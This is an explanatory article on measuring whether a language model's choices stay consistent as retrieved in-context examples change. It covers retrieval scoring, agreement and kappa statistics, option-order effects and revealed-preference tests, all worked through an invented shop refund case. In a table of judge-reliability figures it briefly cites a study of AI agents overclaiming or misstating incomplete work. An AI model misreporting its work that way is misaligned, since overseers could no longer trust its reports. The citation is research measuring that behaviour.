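# Consistency of preferences in in-context learning with retrieved examples

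## What counts as a consistent preference when examples are retrieved?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to carry out a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For instance, if a prompt contains a handful of film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review, the model will usually supply the missing label. Each example, also called a demonstration, exemplar or shot, pairs an input with its answer or decision. Many systems now pick the examples automatically by searching a store of past cases for those most similar to the new case. Because the store changes over time, the same question can come with different examples in March and April.

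A preference here is a tendency to choose one option over another, inferred from the choices themselves. It implies nothing about inner experience. Economists call this a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated one. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the same distinction to language models by asking a model which general principle it favours, then inferring from its choices in concrete scenarios which principle it follows. If a model's choices change whenever the retrieved examples change, though, it is unclear whether the tendency comes from the model or from the examples available for retrieval.

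### How retrieval fills the prompt

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how data affects in-context learning, Schoch and Ji (2025) write the model's full input as C = {I, S, x}, where I is an instruction, S is the set of examples, and x is the new case, or query. Early systems used the same S for every query, written by hand or drawn at random from training data. But accuracy can depend on which examples are drawn. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on one sentiment task with five random example sets. Accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.8% with four of the sets and 86.9% with the fifth.

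Their remedy was to choose new examples for each query, based on similarity to it. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 matched the reference answer 46% of the time with the ten most similar training questions in its prompt and 31% of the time with the ten least similar. Results like these made retrieval popular. LangChain, which sells tools for building applications on language models, now offers to index a customer's examples and pick the most relevant ones for each input.

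In an invented case that later sections also use, an online shop runs an assistant that answers complaints with either a refund or store credit. The shop keeps an example pool of past complaints and the staff's decisions on them. When a customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug, a component called the retriever scores every past complaint against the new one.

One way to score is by word overlap, and the usual formula is BM25. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, a study of examples borrowed from other domains, sets out the standard version; in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) the score of a stored example xᵢ for a query x is, with tf(t, xᵢ) for the number of times the word t occurs in xᵢ:

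$$\text{BM25}(x, x_i) = \sum_{t \in x} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\text{tf}(t,x_i)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{tf}(t,x_i)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|x_i|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Every word the two texts share adds to the score. IDF gives more weight to words that are rare in the pool, so "blender" counts for more than "arrived". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and being longer than the average length (avgdl) lowers a text's score. The constants k₁ and b set the strength of these last two effects. BM25 would give a very low score to an old complaint about a mixer with a broken bowl, because it shares almost no words with the new complaint.

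Embeddings deal with that problem. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector h, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever then computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(x, x_i) = \frac{h_x \cdot h_{x_i}}{\lVert h_x\rVert\,\lVert h_{x_i}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (2021), BM25 picked more useful examples than an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, so embeddings are not always the better choice.

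The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring cases. This top-k selection is the basic method, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, describe more elaborate schemes, such as taking the best match from each of k clusters so that the examples are not all alike. Finally, the system assembles the prompt. For the shop, it would contain the instruction, then k old complaints, each followed by its decision, then the new complaint with the decision left blank. Many systems put the most similar example last, just before the query.

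Both scores compare only the complaint texts, so the retriever does not account for whether an old decision was sensible, who made it, or whether the rule behind it still holds.

Real support systems differ in how much they resemble the invented shop. Wang and Yu's project with the cable company Comcast follows nearly the same design. The system finds past issues similar to the new one, and a language model proposes a solution from them. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes an assistant that retrieves help articles to answer general questions, while refund requests go to a set workflow that guides the user through a form. With past cases, the model has to infer the rule from what somebody once did, whereas help articles state what the company wants to tell people. Research often calls both "retrieval", which is why *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) specifies its retrieval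 of examples separately from its retrieval of evidence documents.

### The choice as a function of the examples

The function f(x, S) gives the model's choice on query x when example set S is in the prompt, with the instruction and model fixed. S includes the order of the examples, so three examples can make six different sets. The model's choice on x is consistent over a collection of example sets if f(x, S) is the same for every S in the collection. If the choice differs between sets, that is a flip. Many systems sample their output with some randomness, so a tester also needs to know how often the choice changes when the same prompt runs twice.

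The definition doesn't specify which example sets belong in the collection, and the measured variance depends heavily on that choice. On a set of film reviews, Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.74 points for random examples but no variance for their retrieval method, which they attribute to the retriever returning the same examples every time. With a frozen pool and a frozen retriever, each query is paired with only one S, so f(x, S) cannot vary. The zero variance therefore reflects the retriever's behaviour and doesn't show how GPT-3 would have responded to the next-best set of neighbours.

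Suppose the shop's pool of past cases changes. With k = 3, the retriever first finds cases at similarity 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84, all of which ended in a refund, and the assistant chooses a refund. Over the following week, the staff store two new cases that ended in store credit, at similarity 0.90 and 0.89. Another customer then sends the same complaint, word for word.

| Similarity to the complaint | Decision in the stored case | In the first prompt | In the second prompt |
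|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | refund | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | store credit | not yet stored | yes |
| 0.89 | store credit | not yet stored | yes |
| 0.88 | refund | yes | no |
| 0.84 | refund | yes | no |

The prompt now contains one refund case and two store-credit cases. If the model switches to store credit, whether that is a fault depends on where the two new cases came from.

If the shop changed its policy on Monday so that goods broken in transit now earn credit, the two new cases are the first decisions under the new rule, and the assistant ought to follow them. The flip is then a warranted change, meaning that the new examples give a reason for it that the task allows. But the policy may not have changed. The two customers may have closed the bank accounts they paid from and asked for credit instead, with the staff recording only the complaint and the outcome. The change is then unwarranted,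 because the current customer gets credit as a result of two other customers' banking arrangements and the wording of their complaints.

The prompt can be identical in both cases, so inspecting f(x, S) cannot show whether a flip is warranted, and a model that sees only complaints and outcomes cannot tell either. Storing the date of each decision, or the policy then in force, would at least give the model access to the reason for the flip.

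The two credit cases are real staff decisions, so they may carry some weight as precedent. But then all the precedents should count, and the five closest cases contain three refunds and two credits. The cut-off at k = 3 turned a majority for refunds into a majority for credit. The shop's own record therefore supports leaving the choice unchanged.

A model that ignores S has perfectly stable answers, but it also makes retrieval pointless. Examples are meant to affect the answer, and *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) shows the effect they should have. It compared two pools of examples on the same test questions. Examples in the ambiguous pool fitted several possible rules, while those in the identifying pool pointed more strongly to one. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying pool, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. A model with perfectly stable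 answers would have gained nothing from the better pool. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), however, argues that examples chosen for similarity often have no meaningful influence on the model's decision.

It is more useful to require that f(x, S) = f(x, S′) only when S and S′ contain the same reasons for a choice. This is harder to test than requiring equality for every pair of sets, because somebody has to judge which reasons the task allows.

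### Right answers, defensible options and imitation

Consistency is easiest to judge where an answer can be right or wrong. If an assistant must work out whether a purchase is still under warranty, the dates determine the answer, so two different answers to the same query cannot both be correct. Retrieved examples may still legitimately change the answer when they specify something the query leaves open, such as which of several rules applies. Otherwise, a change means that at least one of the answers is wrong. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency does not show that its answers are correct.

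If a shop's policy lets staff choose between a refund and credit for a cracked jug, both options are defensible and neither is the one correct answer. Luo and colleagues define a good retriever as one that makes the correct answer more probable, which gives no guidance here. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) makes the related point that, on long-form questions with several valid answers, a system can be accurate every time and still tell different people different things. If the shop's system switches between refund and credit without good reason, the problem is mainly unfairness, because two customers with the same broken jug get different treatment.

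Choices of this sort can also change for good reasons. One scenario from Gu and colleagues has a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person; a variant has it swerve into two. A model that swerves in the first and holds its course in the second has arguably noticed something relevant. (Their test varies the scenario, which is x in the notation here, and involves no retrieved examples.)

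Some systems are meant to imitate a particular person. Suppose the shop's owner, Dana, wants the assistant to decide complaints as she would. Its choices can then be judged against what Dana would choose, which is a fact about her and not about blenders. Examples of her decisions are almost the only evidence of that, so new ones should influence the model's choice. If her deputy decided the two credit cases, they should not influence it, even though they might be good evidence of the shop's general practice. Dana may also be inconsistent, in which case an assistant that is always consistent imitates her poorly.

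### What changes the example set in practice

A retriever tends to return the same results when nothing else changes. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) rebuilt search indexes and ran the same queries five times with fixed random seeds, and all five runs gave identical results. Their tests and the others below used documents rather than worked examples, but the search step is the same. So when S changes, something earlier in the pipeline has usually changed.

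The customer's wording can affect which examples are retrieved. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* had a model paraphrase questions from six datasets and compared the top five passages retrieved for each version. The average overlap, counted as shared passages divided by all distinct passages, ranged from 27% to 52%, or roughly two to three and a half shared passages per pair of lists. Rewording changes the input x as well as the retrieved set S, so either change could cause a flip. The paper separates the two effects by also running every paraphrase with the passages retrieved for the original question.

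New cases push old ones out of the retrieved set, as in the shop example. Wang, Tallent and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920 and found that about 80% of the original top 50 stayed in the top 50, with a range of 64% to 92% across queries for one of the index types. This is about what we would expect, since the old documents made up 80% of the enlarged pool. By the same arithmetic, a set of three examples would stay the same after such an update only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The old documents that remained kept their relative order exactly, because the similarity between two vectors does not depend on what else is in the pool. BM25 can reorder old cases, because its word weights and average document length are calculated from the whole pool. For example, a run of blender complaints makes "blender" count for less in every stored case.

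Deleting an example can also change the majority. If the shop removed the credit case at 0.90, the refund at 0.88 would be retrieved again and refunds would again be in the majority. Tools can at least record these changes. LangChain, for example, creates a new version of a dataset whenever someone adds, edits or deletes an example.

Switching to a new embedding model disturbs retrieval more. Wang, Tallent and colleagues ran the same 100 queries through three encoders and found that any two shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents. Operators do not always choose when to switch. Users whose calls had begun to fail learned in a thread on Google's developer forum, *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), that Google had deprecated both embedding models and recommended a successor.

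Changing k, the number of retrieved examples, can also change which outcome the examples favor, and an engineer may change it just to shorten the prompt. After the two credit cases are added, retrieval from the same pool on the same day returns a single refund at k = 1, a majority for credit at k = 3, and a majority for refunds at k = 5.

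## How is agreement across example sets measured?

To measure whether examples affect a model's choice, a tester varies the examples while keeping the exact wording of the query x, the instruction, the model version and the sampling settings fixed. For each example set S, the tester records the choice f(x, S) and, if the provider reveals them, the model's probabilities for the options.

The tester also has to decide which example sets to try. Random draws from the pool are easy to make, but they contain cases that a retriever would never return, so they may exaggerate how much the choice changes in practice. Sets that a live system could retrieve make a fairer test. For the online shop, that could mean retrieving from the pool as it stood at the end of each of the last ten weeks, or hiding a random tenth of the stored complaints before each retrieval. Logging the decisions in each set also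 helps. Every statistic below counts warranted and unwarranted flips alike, and the tester needs the log to separate them afterwards.

### Counting agreement on one query

Suppose the tester runs the cracked-jug complaint with ten different example sets, and the model chooses option A (refund) seven times and option B (store credit) three times. The majority share, which is the share of runs that gave the most common choice, is 0.70.

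The agreement rate compares the runs in pairs. Ten example sets make 45 pairs. The seven A runs make 21 pairs that agree and the three B runs make 3, so the agreement rate is (21 + 3)/45 = 0.53. In general, if option o was chosen n_o times in n runs,

$$a = \frac{\sum_o n_o(n_o-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs that differ, 1 − a, or 0.47 here. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead defines it as one minus the majority share, which would give 0.30 for the same ten choices. Some testers might compare every set with one reference set, such as the examples in use today. Three of the other nine runs differ from the reference run if it chose A, and seven differ if it chose B. The pairwise rate averages over all ten possible references, so it doesn't depend on which set is the reference.

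An agreement rate of 0.53 is only slightly above the 0.50 that a model would average by tossing a fair coin. With two options and ten runs, the lowest possible rate is 20/45 = 0.44, from a 5–5 split. Coin tosses would also produce a 7–3 split or a more lopsided one about a third of the time, so the majority share of 0.70 suggests a leaning towards refunds, but these ten runs cannot establish it.

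### Subtracting the model's own randomness

Some of the disagreement may not come from the examples, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, the tester runs one prompt, with its examples unchanged, ten more times. If the model chooses A nine times and B once, 36 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, so the repeat-run agreement is 0.80. Subtracting the agreement across example sets gives 0.80 − 0.53 = 0.27, an estimate of how much disagreement the examples add.

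The gap has a simple meaning. Let p_S be the probability that the model chooses A when example set S is in the prompt. Two runs with the same set agree with probability p_S² + (1 − p_S)². Two runs with different sets S and S′ agree with probability p_S p_S′ + (1 − p_S)(1 − p_S′). Averaging the first expression over all sets gives the repeat-run agreement r, and averaging the second over all pairs of different sets gives a. Subtracting one from the other, most terms cancel:

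$$r - a = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_S)$$

The gap is twice the sample variance (with n − 1 in the denominator), across example sets, of the probability of choosing A. A gap of 0.27 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the examples would be changing the refund probability a lot.

That reading assumes that the one repeated prompt is typical. The sets that produced store credit could leave the model close to undecided, in which case the average repeat-run agreement is below 0.80 and the gap is smaller. Repeating several of the prompts guards against this. A study also has to average the gap over many queries, because one query provides too little data to interpret it. If the model chose B equally often in both conditions, splits at least as far apart as 7–3 and 9–1 would still occur about 58% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

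In *JudgeSense* (2026), Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang use the same subtraction to study rewording. They tested 25 language models as judges, which read a text or a pair of texts and return a verdict. Each of 880 items went to a judge four times, twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and most of all when the judge had to give a rating from one to five. The design can easily be applied to examples by running each query twice with set S and twice with set S′, which gives both agreement rates for four calls per query.

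Bellibatlu and colleagues also found a weakness in the subtraction. If a judge often disagrees with itself on repeat runs, a change of wording has little agreement left to reduce, so the gap shrinks towards zero and the judge looks insensitive to wording. One judge had a smaller gap inside an agent harness (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) than through a direct call, because its agreement with itself fell more than its agreement across wordings. The researchers therefore report the gap but do not interpret it when a judge's repeat-run agreement on a task is below 0.90.

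The worked example would fail that test if 0.80 were the average for the whole task. With two options and many example sets, expected agreement cannot fall much below 0.5, so a repeat-run agreement of 0.80 limits the gap to about 0.30. A gap of 0.27 is therefore close to the largest the method could detect. At the same level of noise, a gap of 0.05 would be weak evidence that the examples had little effect.

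Setting the temperature to zero can also mislead, because it can make a small difference between example sets look like complete disagreement. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable option. Suppose a model choosing between a refund and credit gives the refund a probability of 0.6 with one example set and 0.4 with another. With ordinary sampling, two runs with the same set agree 52% of the time, and two runs with different sets agree 48% of the time. At temperature zero, the first set always yields a refund and the second always yields credit, so repeat runs agree perfectly and the two sets never agree. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point for reworded prompts that a judge can gain one kind of stability while losing the other.

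### Recent figures for repeat-run agreement

Most of the recent measurements of repeat-run agreement come from models working as judges. Their verdicts are choices among a few options, like the choice between refund and credit. None of the figures below involves retrieved examples. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had admitted that their work was incomplete, left this out or misstated it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a spot check of a language model named Luna, which graded answers against set criteria. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had twelve models repeat eight kinds of judgment, such as whether a text was harmful.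 Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of good answers.

| Judge | Source | Runs per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | 8 on 774 items | all runs agree on 91.1% of items; mean majority share 0.977 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, temperature 0 | *Pinned and Still Unstable* | 10 on 50 items | all runs agree on 80.0% of items; mean flip rate 6.4% |
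| Luna | *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | 2 on 82 items | both runs agree on 86.6% of items |
| Twelve models, temperature 0 | Biskupski and Kleber | 5 on 534 items | agreement of at least 95.5% for every model and prompt |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 0 | Yagubyan | 10 on 29 items | 2.8% and 7.9% of runs depart from the majority |

The rows cannot be used to rank the judges, because they differ in item difficulty and in the statistic used. Unanimity, for example, becomes less likely with each extra run. If each run has a 2% chance of departing from the usual verdict, two runs agree about 96% of the time, but ten runs are unanimous only about 82% of the time.

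The table shows that temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Yagubyan thinks the likely cause is how providers run their models, for example how they batch requests and round numbers. At the default temperature of 1, the two models' verdicts differed from their majority verdict in 13.6% of runs on average. That experiment also randomised which answer came first, so the figure combines the effect of position with randomness in the models' output.

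The disagreement is concentrated in a minority of items. All of Gemini's changes of verdict fell on ten of the 50 items, where agreement between repeat runs was about 0.68, compared with about 0.94 over all items. Yagubyan found a similar pattern at temperature 1, with runs departing from the majority 2.9% of the time on the 14 easier questions and 23.6% on the other 15. The baseline therefore has to come from the same queries as the comparison, because an average over all items is no use for a single close case. If a tester found agreement of 0.68 across example sets on one of Gemini's ten doubtful items and subtracted it from 0.94, they would attribute the gap of 0.26 to the examples when it was entirely noise.

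### The spread of probabilities

The agreement rate doesn't show how much the examples change the probabilities. If ten example sets give refunds probabilities between 0.55 and 0.95, a refund is always the most probable option, yet one more credit case in the pool might change that. For another query, the choice might flip because the probability moved from 0.51 to 0.49, a small change that still gives the customer a different outcome. Reporting the standard deviation or range of p_S alongside the agreement rate distinguishes these cases.

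*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports how often verdicts and probabilities changed when Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict, judged the same items five times. On a set of graded chemistry answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once under two of the question formats. Under every format, verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. The probabilities were much less stable than the verdicts. Depending on the format, between 4.2% and 35.8% of items kept exactly the same probability in all five passes.

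Many providers do not reveal probabilities. A tester can estimate p_S by running each prompt several times and counting refunds, but the estimates will vary between sets even when the examples have no effect. With a true probability of 0.7 and five runs per set, random variation alone gives the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.20. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* corrects for the limited number of calls before attributing any of the variation to the prompt, and a study of examples needs a similar correction.

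### Why accuracy and average scores are not enough

On tasks with a correct answer, it is tempting to compare accuracy under different example sets and skip the pairwise counts. But equal accuracy is compatible with a lot of disagreement. Suppose two example sets each give 80% accuracy on 100 two-option questions. Each set produces 20 errors. If the errors fall on the same 20 questions, the model answers all 100 identically. If they fall on different questions, it gives different answers on 40 of them. In general, with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a share b of questions that both sets get wrong, the two disagree on

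$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

Independent errors would give b = 0.04 and disagreement on 32% of the questions.

The same arithmetic applies to the film reviews in the previous section, where four of the five random example sets gave GPT-3 accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%. Given only these accuracies, GPT-3's predictions with the best and worst of those four sets could have differed on anywhere from 1.9% to 10.3% of the reviews.

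*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that an overall score can stay nearly the same while individual outcomes change. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to 500 prompts, both with changed instructions and in reruns with the original instructions. Putting accuracy first among the criteria raised the share of prompts with a different outcome by 6.7 percentage points over the reruns, but barely moved the overall score. Dropping several instructions and asking for a verdict without reasoning raised that share by 28.2 points over the reruns and lowered the overall score by 4.09 points. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, all ten Gemini runs produced the same overall winner, although Gemini's verdicts varied on a fifth of the items.

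Accuracy isn't defined for refund-or-credit cases. The nearest substitute is the overall share of refunds, but like accuracy, it can stay the same when individual decisions change. For example, the share can stay at 70% while different customers receive the refunds.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can also overstate a model's consistency when one option is much more common than the other. Suppose the shop's assistant handles the same 100 complaints twice, once with examples from the March pool and once with examples from the April pool, and grants 90 refunds each time. It grants a refund both times on 84 complaints and credit both times on 4, so the two runs agree on 88%. But two unrelated sets of decisions with 90% refunds would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance.

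Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a model achieves:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the shop, κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Kappa is low because only four of the sixteen complaints that received credit at least once received it both times. In Yagubyan's data, two judges whose majority verdicts matched on 76% of questions had a kappa of 0.51. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two sets of decisions.

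Kappa is undefined when the assistant makes the same decision on every query with both pools. If it granted all 100 refunds each time, chance agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 0/0, even though the preference would be as consistent as possible. Because kappa's correction counts agreement that comes from a strong general leaning as chance agreement, a study should also report raw agreement. Kappa is also calculated over many queries, so it has no sensible value for the single cracked-jug complaint.

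### Controlling for option order, labels and example order

A model may choose an option because of its position in the prompt. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues tested this on 30 models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). Each model received 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The prompts varied in the larger sum, the stated deadline, the framing of the scenario, the order of the two options, and their labels (a/b or x/y).

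Order stability is the share of cases in which a model makes the same choice when the two options are swapped. The study counts a case only if both orders produced a readable answer. This keeps the figures comparable, because the bias towards a position then cannot exceed the share of cases in which the choice changed. The next table gives the results for five of the models when the prompt set no deadline.

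| Model | Chooses ten-year option when it comes second | Chooses ten-year option when it comes first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly pick whichever option comes second, which looks like a mild preference for waiting in the last column. The small Qwen model is stable here, but when the prompt gave a two-year deadline, its choice changed with the order in every case and it chose the ten-year option exactly half the time. Stability is separate from coherence, which is whether a choice suits the stated deadline. Changing the option labels from a/b to x/y made little difference to most models when the deadline matched one of the two payment dates, but several model families became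 less stable at deadlines of one to five years.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not vary in-context examples, so their results do not directly measure the effect of retrieval. They do show how option order can distort such measurements. An assistant that always picks the first option will make the same choice with all ten example sets if every prompt lists refund before credit, giving an agreement rate of 1.0. If the order varies at random, the same assistant's choice will often change, and a tester may wrongly attribute the changes to the examples. Testers can avoid these errors by running every example set with both option orders and calculating agreement separately within each order. They can then also count how many choices stay the same when the order is reversed.

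Option labels need more care when the prompt contains examples, because a set in which most past decisions are labelled "A" may lead the model to favour the letter itself. Writing out the options, such as "refund" and "store credit", avoids the problem. Otherwise, the tester can swap the letters in both the examples and the query, which leaves the reasons for each decision unchanged.

To test whether order or content matters, the tester first shuffles the same k examples and measures agreement across the shuffles, then replaces some examples while keeping the ordering rule fixed, such as placing the most similar example last. Real updates usually change both the content and the order, since a new closest match shifts every other example by one place. A tester can try every order of three examples, but eight examples have 40,320 orders, so larger sets require a sample of the possible orders.

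Testing a query with ten example sets, two option orders, two kinds of label and two repeats takes 80 calls, not counting any shuffling.

### The ICL Consistency Test

*The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) was an early attempt to build such comparisons into a standard benchmark. It covers one kind of task, in which the model reads a short passage and decides whether a claim follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. The test uses 600 items from each of two existing datasets and presents each item in 96 setups, for 57,600 prompts per dataset.

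The setups combine seven factors, each with two settings. Four concern the examples: whether there are two or five, whether their answers are balanced across the options, whether they all have the same answer, and whether they come from a different task. The other three concern the wording of the instructions, including those attached to the examples. For each factor, Weber and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after changing it, with the other factors held constant, and calculated Cohen's kappa. The model's overall score is the average kappa across the factors. They also estimated how much each factor raised or lowered accuracy, since a factor that helps the model find the right answer ought to change some answers.

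The test covered eight models, Meta's LLaMA at four sizes and Alpaca, a version of each trained to follow instructions. No factor in any model had a kappa above 0.75. The largest model's accuracy on the harder dataset varied by up to 40 points depending on the setup. The instruction-trained models were generally more consistent than the others, and their consistency improved with size. The models date from 2023, so their scores should not be applied to current ones.

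A more lasting problem with the overall score is that it mixes warranted with unwarranted changes in a model's answers. *Mind the instructions* (2023), a companion study by the same three researchers, sorted their factors into those that should change a model's answers and those that should not. It put the number of examples, the balance of their answers and the quality of the instructions in the first group. All three also count towards the average kappa in the consistency test, so a model loses points for responding to them. The companion study found that the makeup of the examples had a small but reliable effect on accuracy, and that the instruction attached to the query had by far the largest effect.

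Both studies drew their examples at random from training data, and neither has a factor that only replaces one ordinary example set with another, so neither measures exactly what a retriever does.

### Separating the retriever from the model

In a live system, the query's wording, the retrieved examples and the model's randomness can vary together. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, the source of the overlap figures in the previous section, divides the problem into three measurements. Its data are retrieved documents and reworded questions, so its numbers do not describe worked examples, but the method is easy to adapt to them.

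Retriever consistency compares only the retrieved documents, averaging the overlap already described over every pair of paraphrases of a question. End-to-end consistency lets each paraphrase retrieve its own documents and compares the final answers. Generator consistency gives every paraphrase the documents retrieved for the original question, so that only the wording differs. The last two measures are the average similarity between pairs of answers. For a choice between fixed options, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so the average is the agreement rate.

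End-to-end consistency was 77.8 out of 100 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a language model to judge whether two answers contained the same information. Keeping the documents fixed raised it to 88.5. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, it rose from 48.2 to 69.7. The gain across all six datasets was between 9 and 22 points, a rough estimate of how much the changing documents contributed to inconsistency. Even with fixed documents and no random sampling, consistency stayed 11 to 32 points below 100, largely because of the rewording.

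Overlap in the retrieved documents was a poor predictor of how consistent the answers were. TriviaQA had the most consistent answers of the six datasets but an overlap of only 32.5%. The dataset with the highest overlap, 52.4%, had an end-to-end consistency of 65.5. A system's operator therefore cannot infer from the search results alone that the answers are stable.

For example retrieval, the three measurements need a fourth:

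| Measurement | Query wording | Example set | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever consistency | varies, or the pool changes | compared directly | how much the retrieved cases change |
| Model with fixed examples | varies | fixed | sensitivity to wording |
| End to end | varies | retrieved anew each time | what users experience |
| Examples only | fixed | varies | sensitivity to the examples |

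The last row uses the procedure from the start of this section, in which the tester runs the original wording with each example set retrieved for the different paraphrases. This measures the effect of the examples directly, whereas subtracting one consistency score from another can mislead if the model reacts to a particular wording only when certain examples accompany it. If the query wording never varies, the second row measures only repeat-run agreement.

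The overlap measure also needs a supplement, because it ignores the order of the cases and the decisions attached to them. The shop's two prompts from the previous section share one of five distinct cases, an overlap of 0.2. The replacements turned three refunds into one refund and two credits, but the overlap would still be 0.2 if both replacement cases had been refunds. Recording the split of decisions in each retrieved set, as well as the overlap, shows whether the decisions changed along with the cases.

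## Do a model's choices add up to one coherent preference?

A model can answer each question the same way every time and still have no coherent preference across questions. Suppose the online shop's assistant can also send a replacement blender. It always chooses a refund over store credit, store credit over a replacement, and a replacement over a refund. The agreement rate is 1.0 on all three questions, but no remedy is the favourite, because each one loses to another. These choices break transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A trader could exploit such a cycle by charging a small fee for each swap, which economists call a money pump.

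Retrieval could produce a cycle like this even if the pool of examples never changes, because the retriever may pick different past cases for "refund or credit?" than for "credit or replacement?". Each question gets the same examples and the same answer every time, but the three answers are based on different groups of cases.

### Testing purchases against one another

Purchases can reveal contradictions in a buyer's choices because they show what the buyer chose and what else the buyer could have afforded. Revealed preference theory builds on this idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the theory's main results from Samuelson in 1938 to Varian in 1982.

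Suppose the shop lets its assistant spend $10 on a gift of tea and coffee after a bad order. When tea costs $1 an ounce and coffee $2, it buys 2 ounces of tea and 4 of coffee. When the prices swap, it buys 4 ounces of tea and 2 of coffee. Each time, it could have bought the other gift for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on more tea or coffee. If more tea and coffee is always better, no single preference explains both purchases.

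To state the rule in general, let p_t be the prices at purchase t and x_t the quantities bought. The bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if x_s was affordable when the buyer chose x_t, that is, if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t. Several such comparisons can form a chain. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that whenever a chain leads from x_t to x_s,

$$p_s\cdot x_t \ge p_s\cdot x_s$$

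In words, x_t must not have been cheaper than x_s when the buyer chose x_s. The two gifts break the axiom because 8 is less than 10. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why economists rely on this condition. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function, which gives every possible bundle a score. If they do, no further test of the same purchases could show them to be incoherent.

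One slip is enough to fail GARP, and people usually do fail it. Only 20 of the 154 consumers whose choices *GARP-EFM* (2026) analysed passed over 50 budgets. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) therefore measures how serious the violations are. It counts x_t as preferred to x_s only if x_s cost no more than a fraction e of the amount spent:

$$p_t\cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t\cdot x_t)$$

The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means the choices are fully consistent with maximising some utility function. For the gifts, the condition is 8 ≤ 10e, so the contradiction lasts until e falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI.

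### Pooling purchases made with different examples

Suppose the assistant made the two purchases with different example sets in its prompt. An inconsistency requires at least two purchases, so neither set shows a problem alone, but the two purchases together still score 0.8. A real test needs several purchases per set. In the next table, the past gifts were mostly coffee in set S and mostly tea in set S′, and the assistant copies those proportions.

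| Example set | Price of tea, coffee | Ounces of tea, coffee bought |
|---|---|---|
| S | $1, $2 | 2, 4 |
| S | $2, $1 | 2.5, 5 |
| S′ | $2, $1 | 4, 2 |
| S′ | $1, $2 | 5, 2.5 |

The purchases under S are consistent. The larger gift would have cost $12.50 at the first prices, so the assistant never rejected it when it was affordable. The same holds for S′, and each set has a CCEI of 1. The pooled purchases contain the original contradiction and have a CCEI of 0.8.

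The general test computes the index e_S within each example set and then the index for all the purchases together. The pooled index can never be the higher one:

$$e_{\text{pool}} \le \min_S e_S$$

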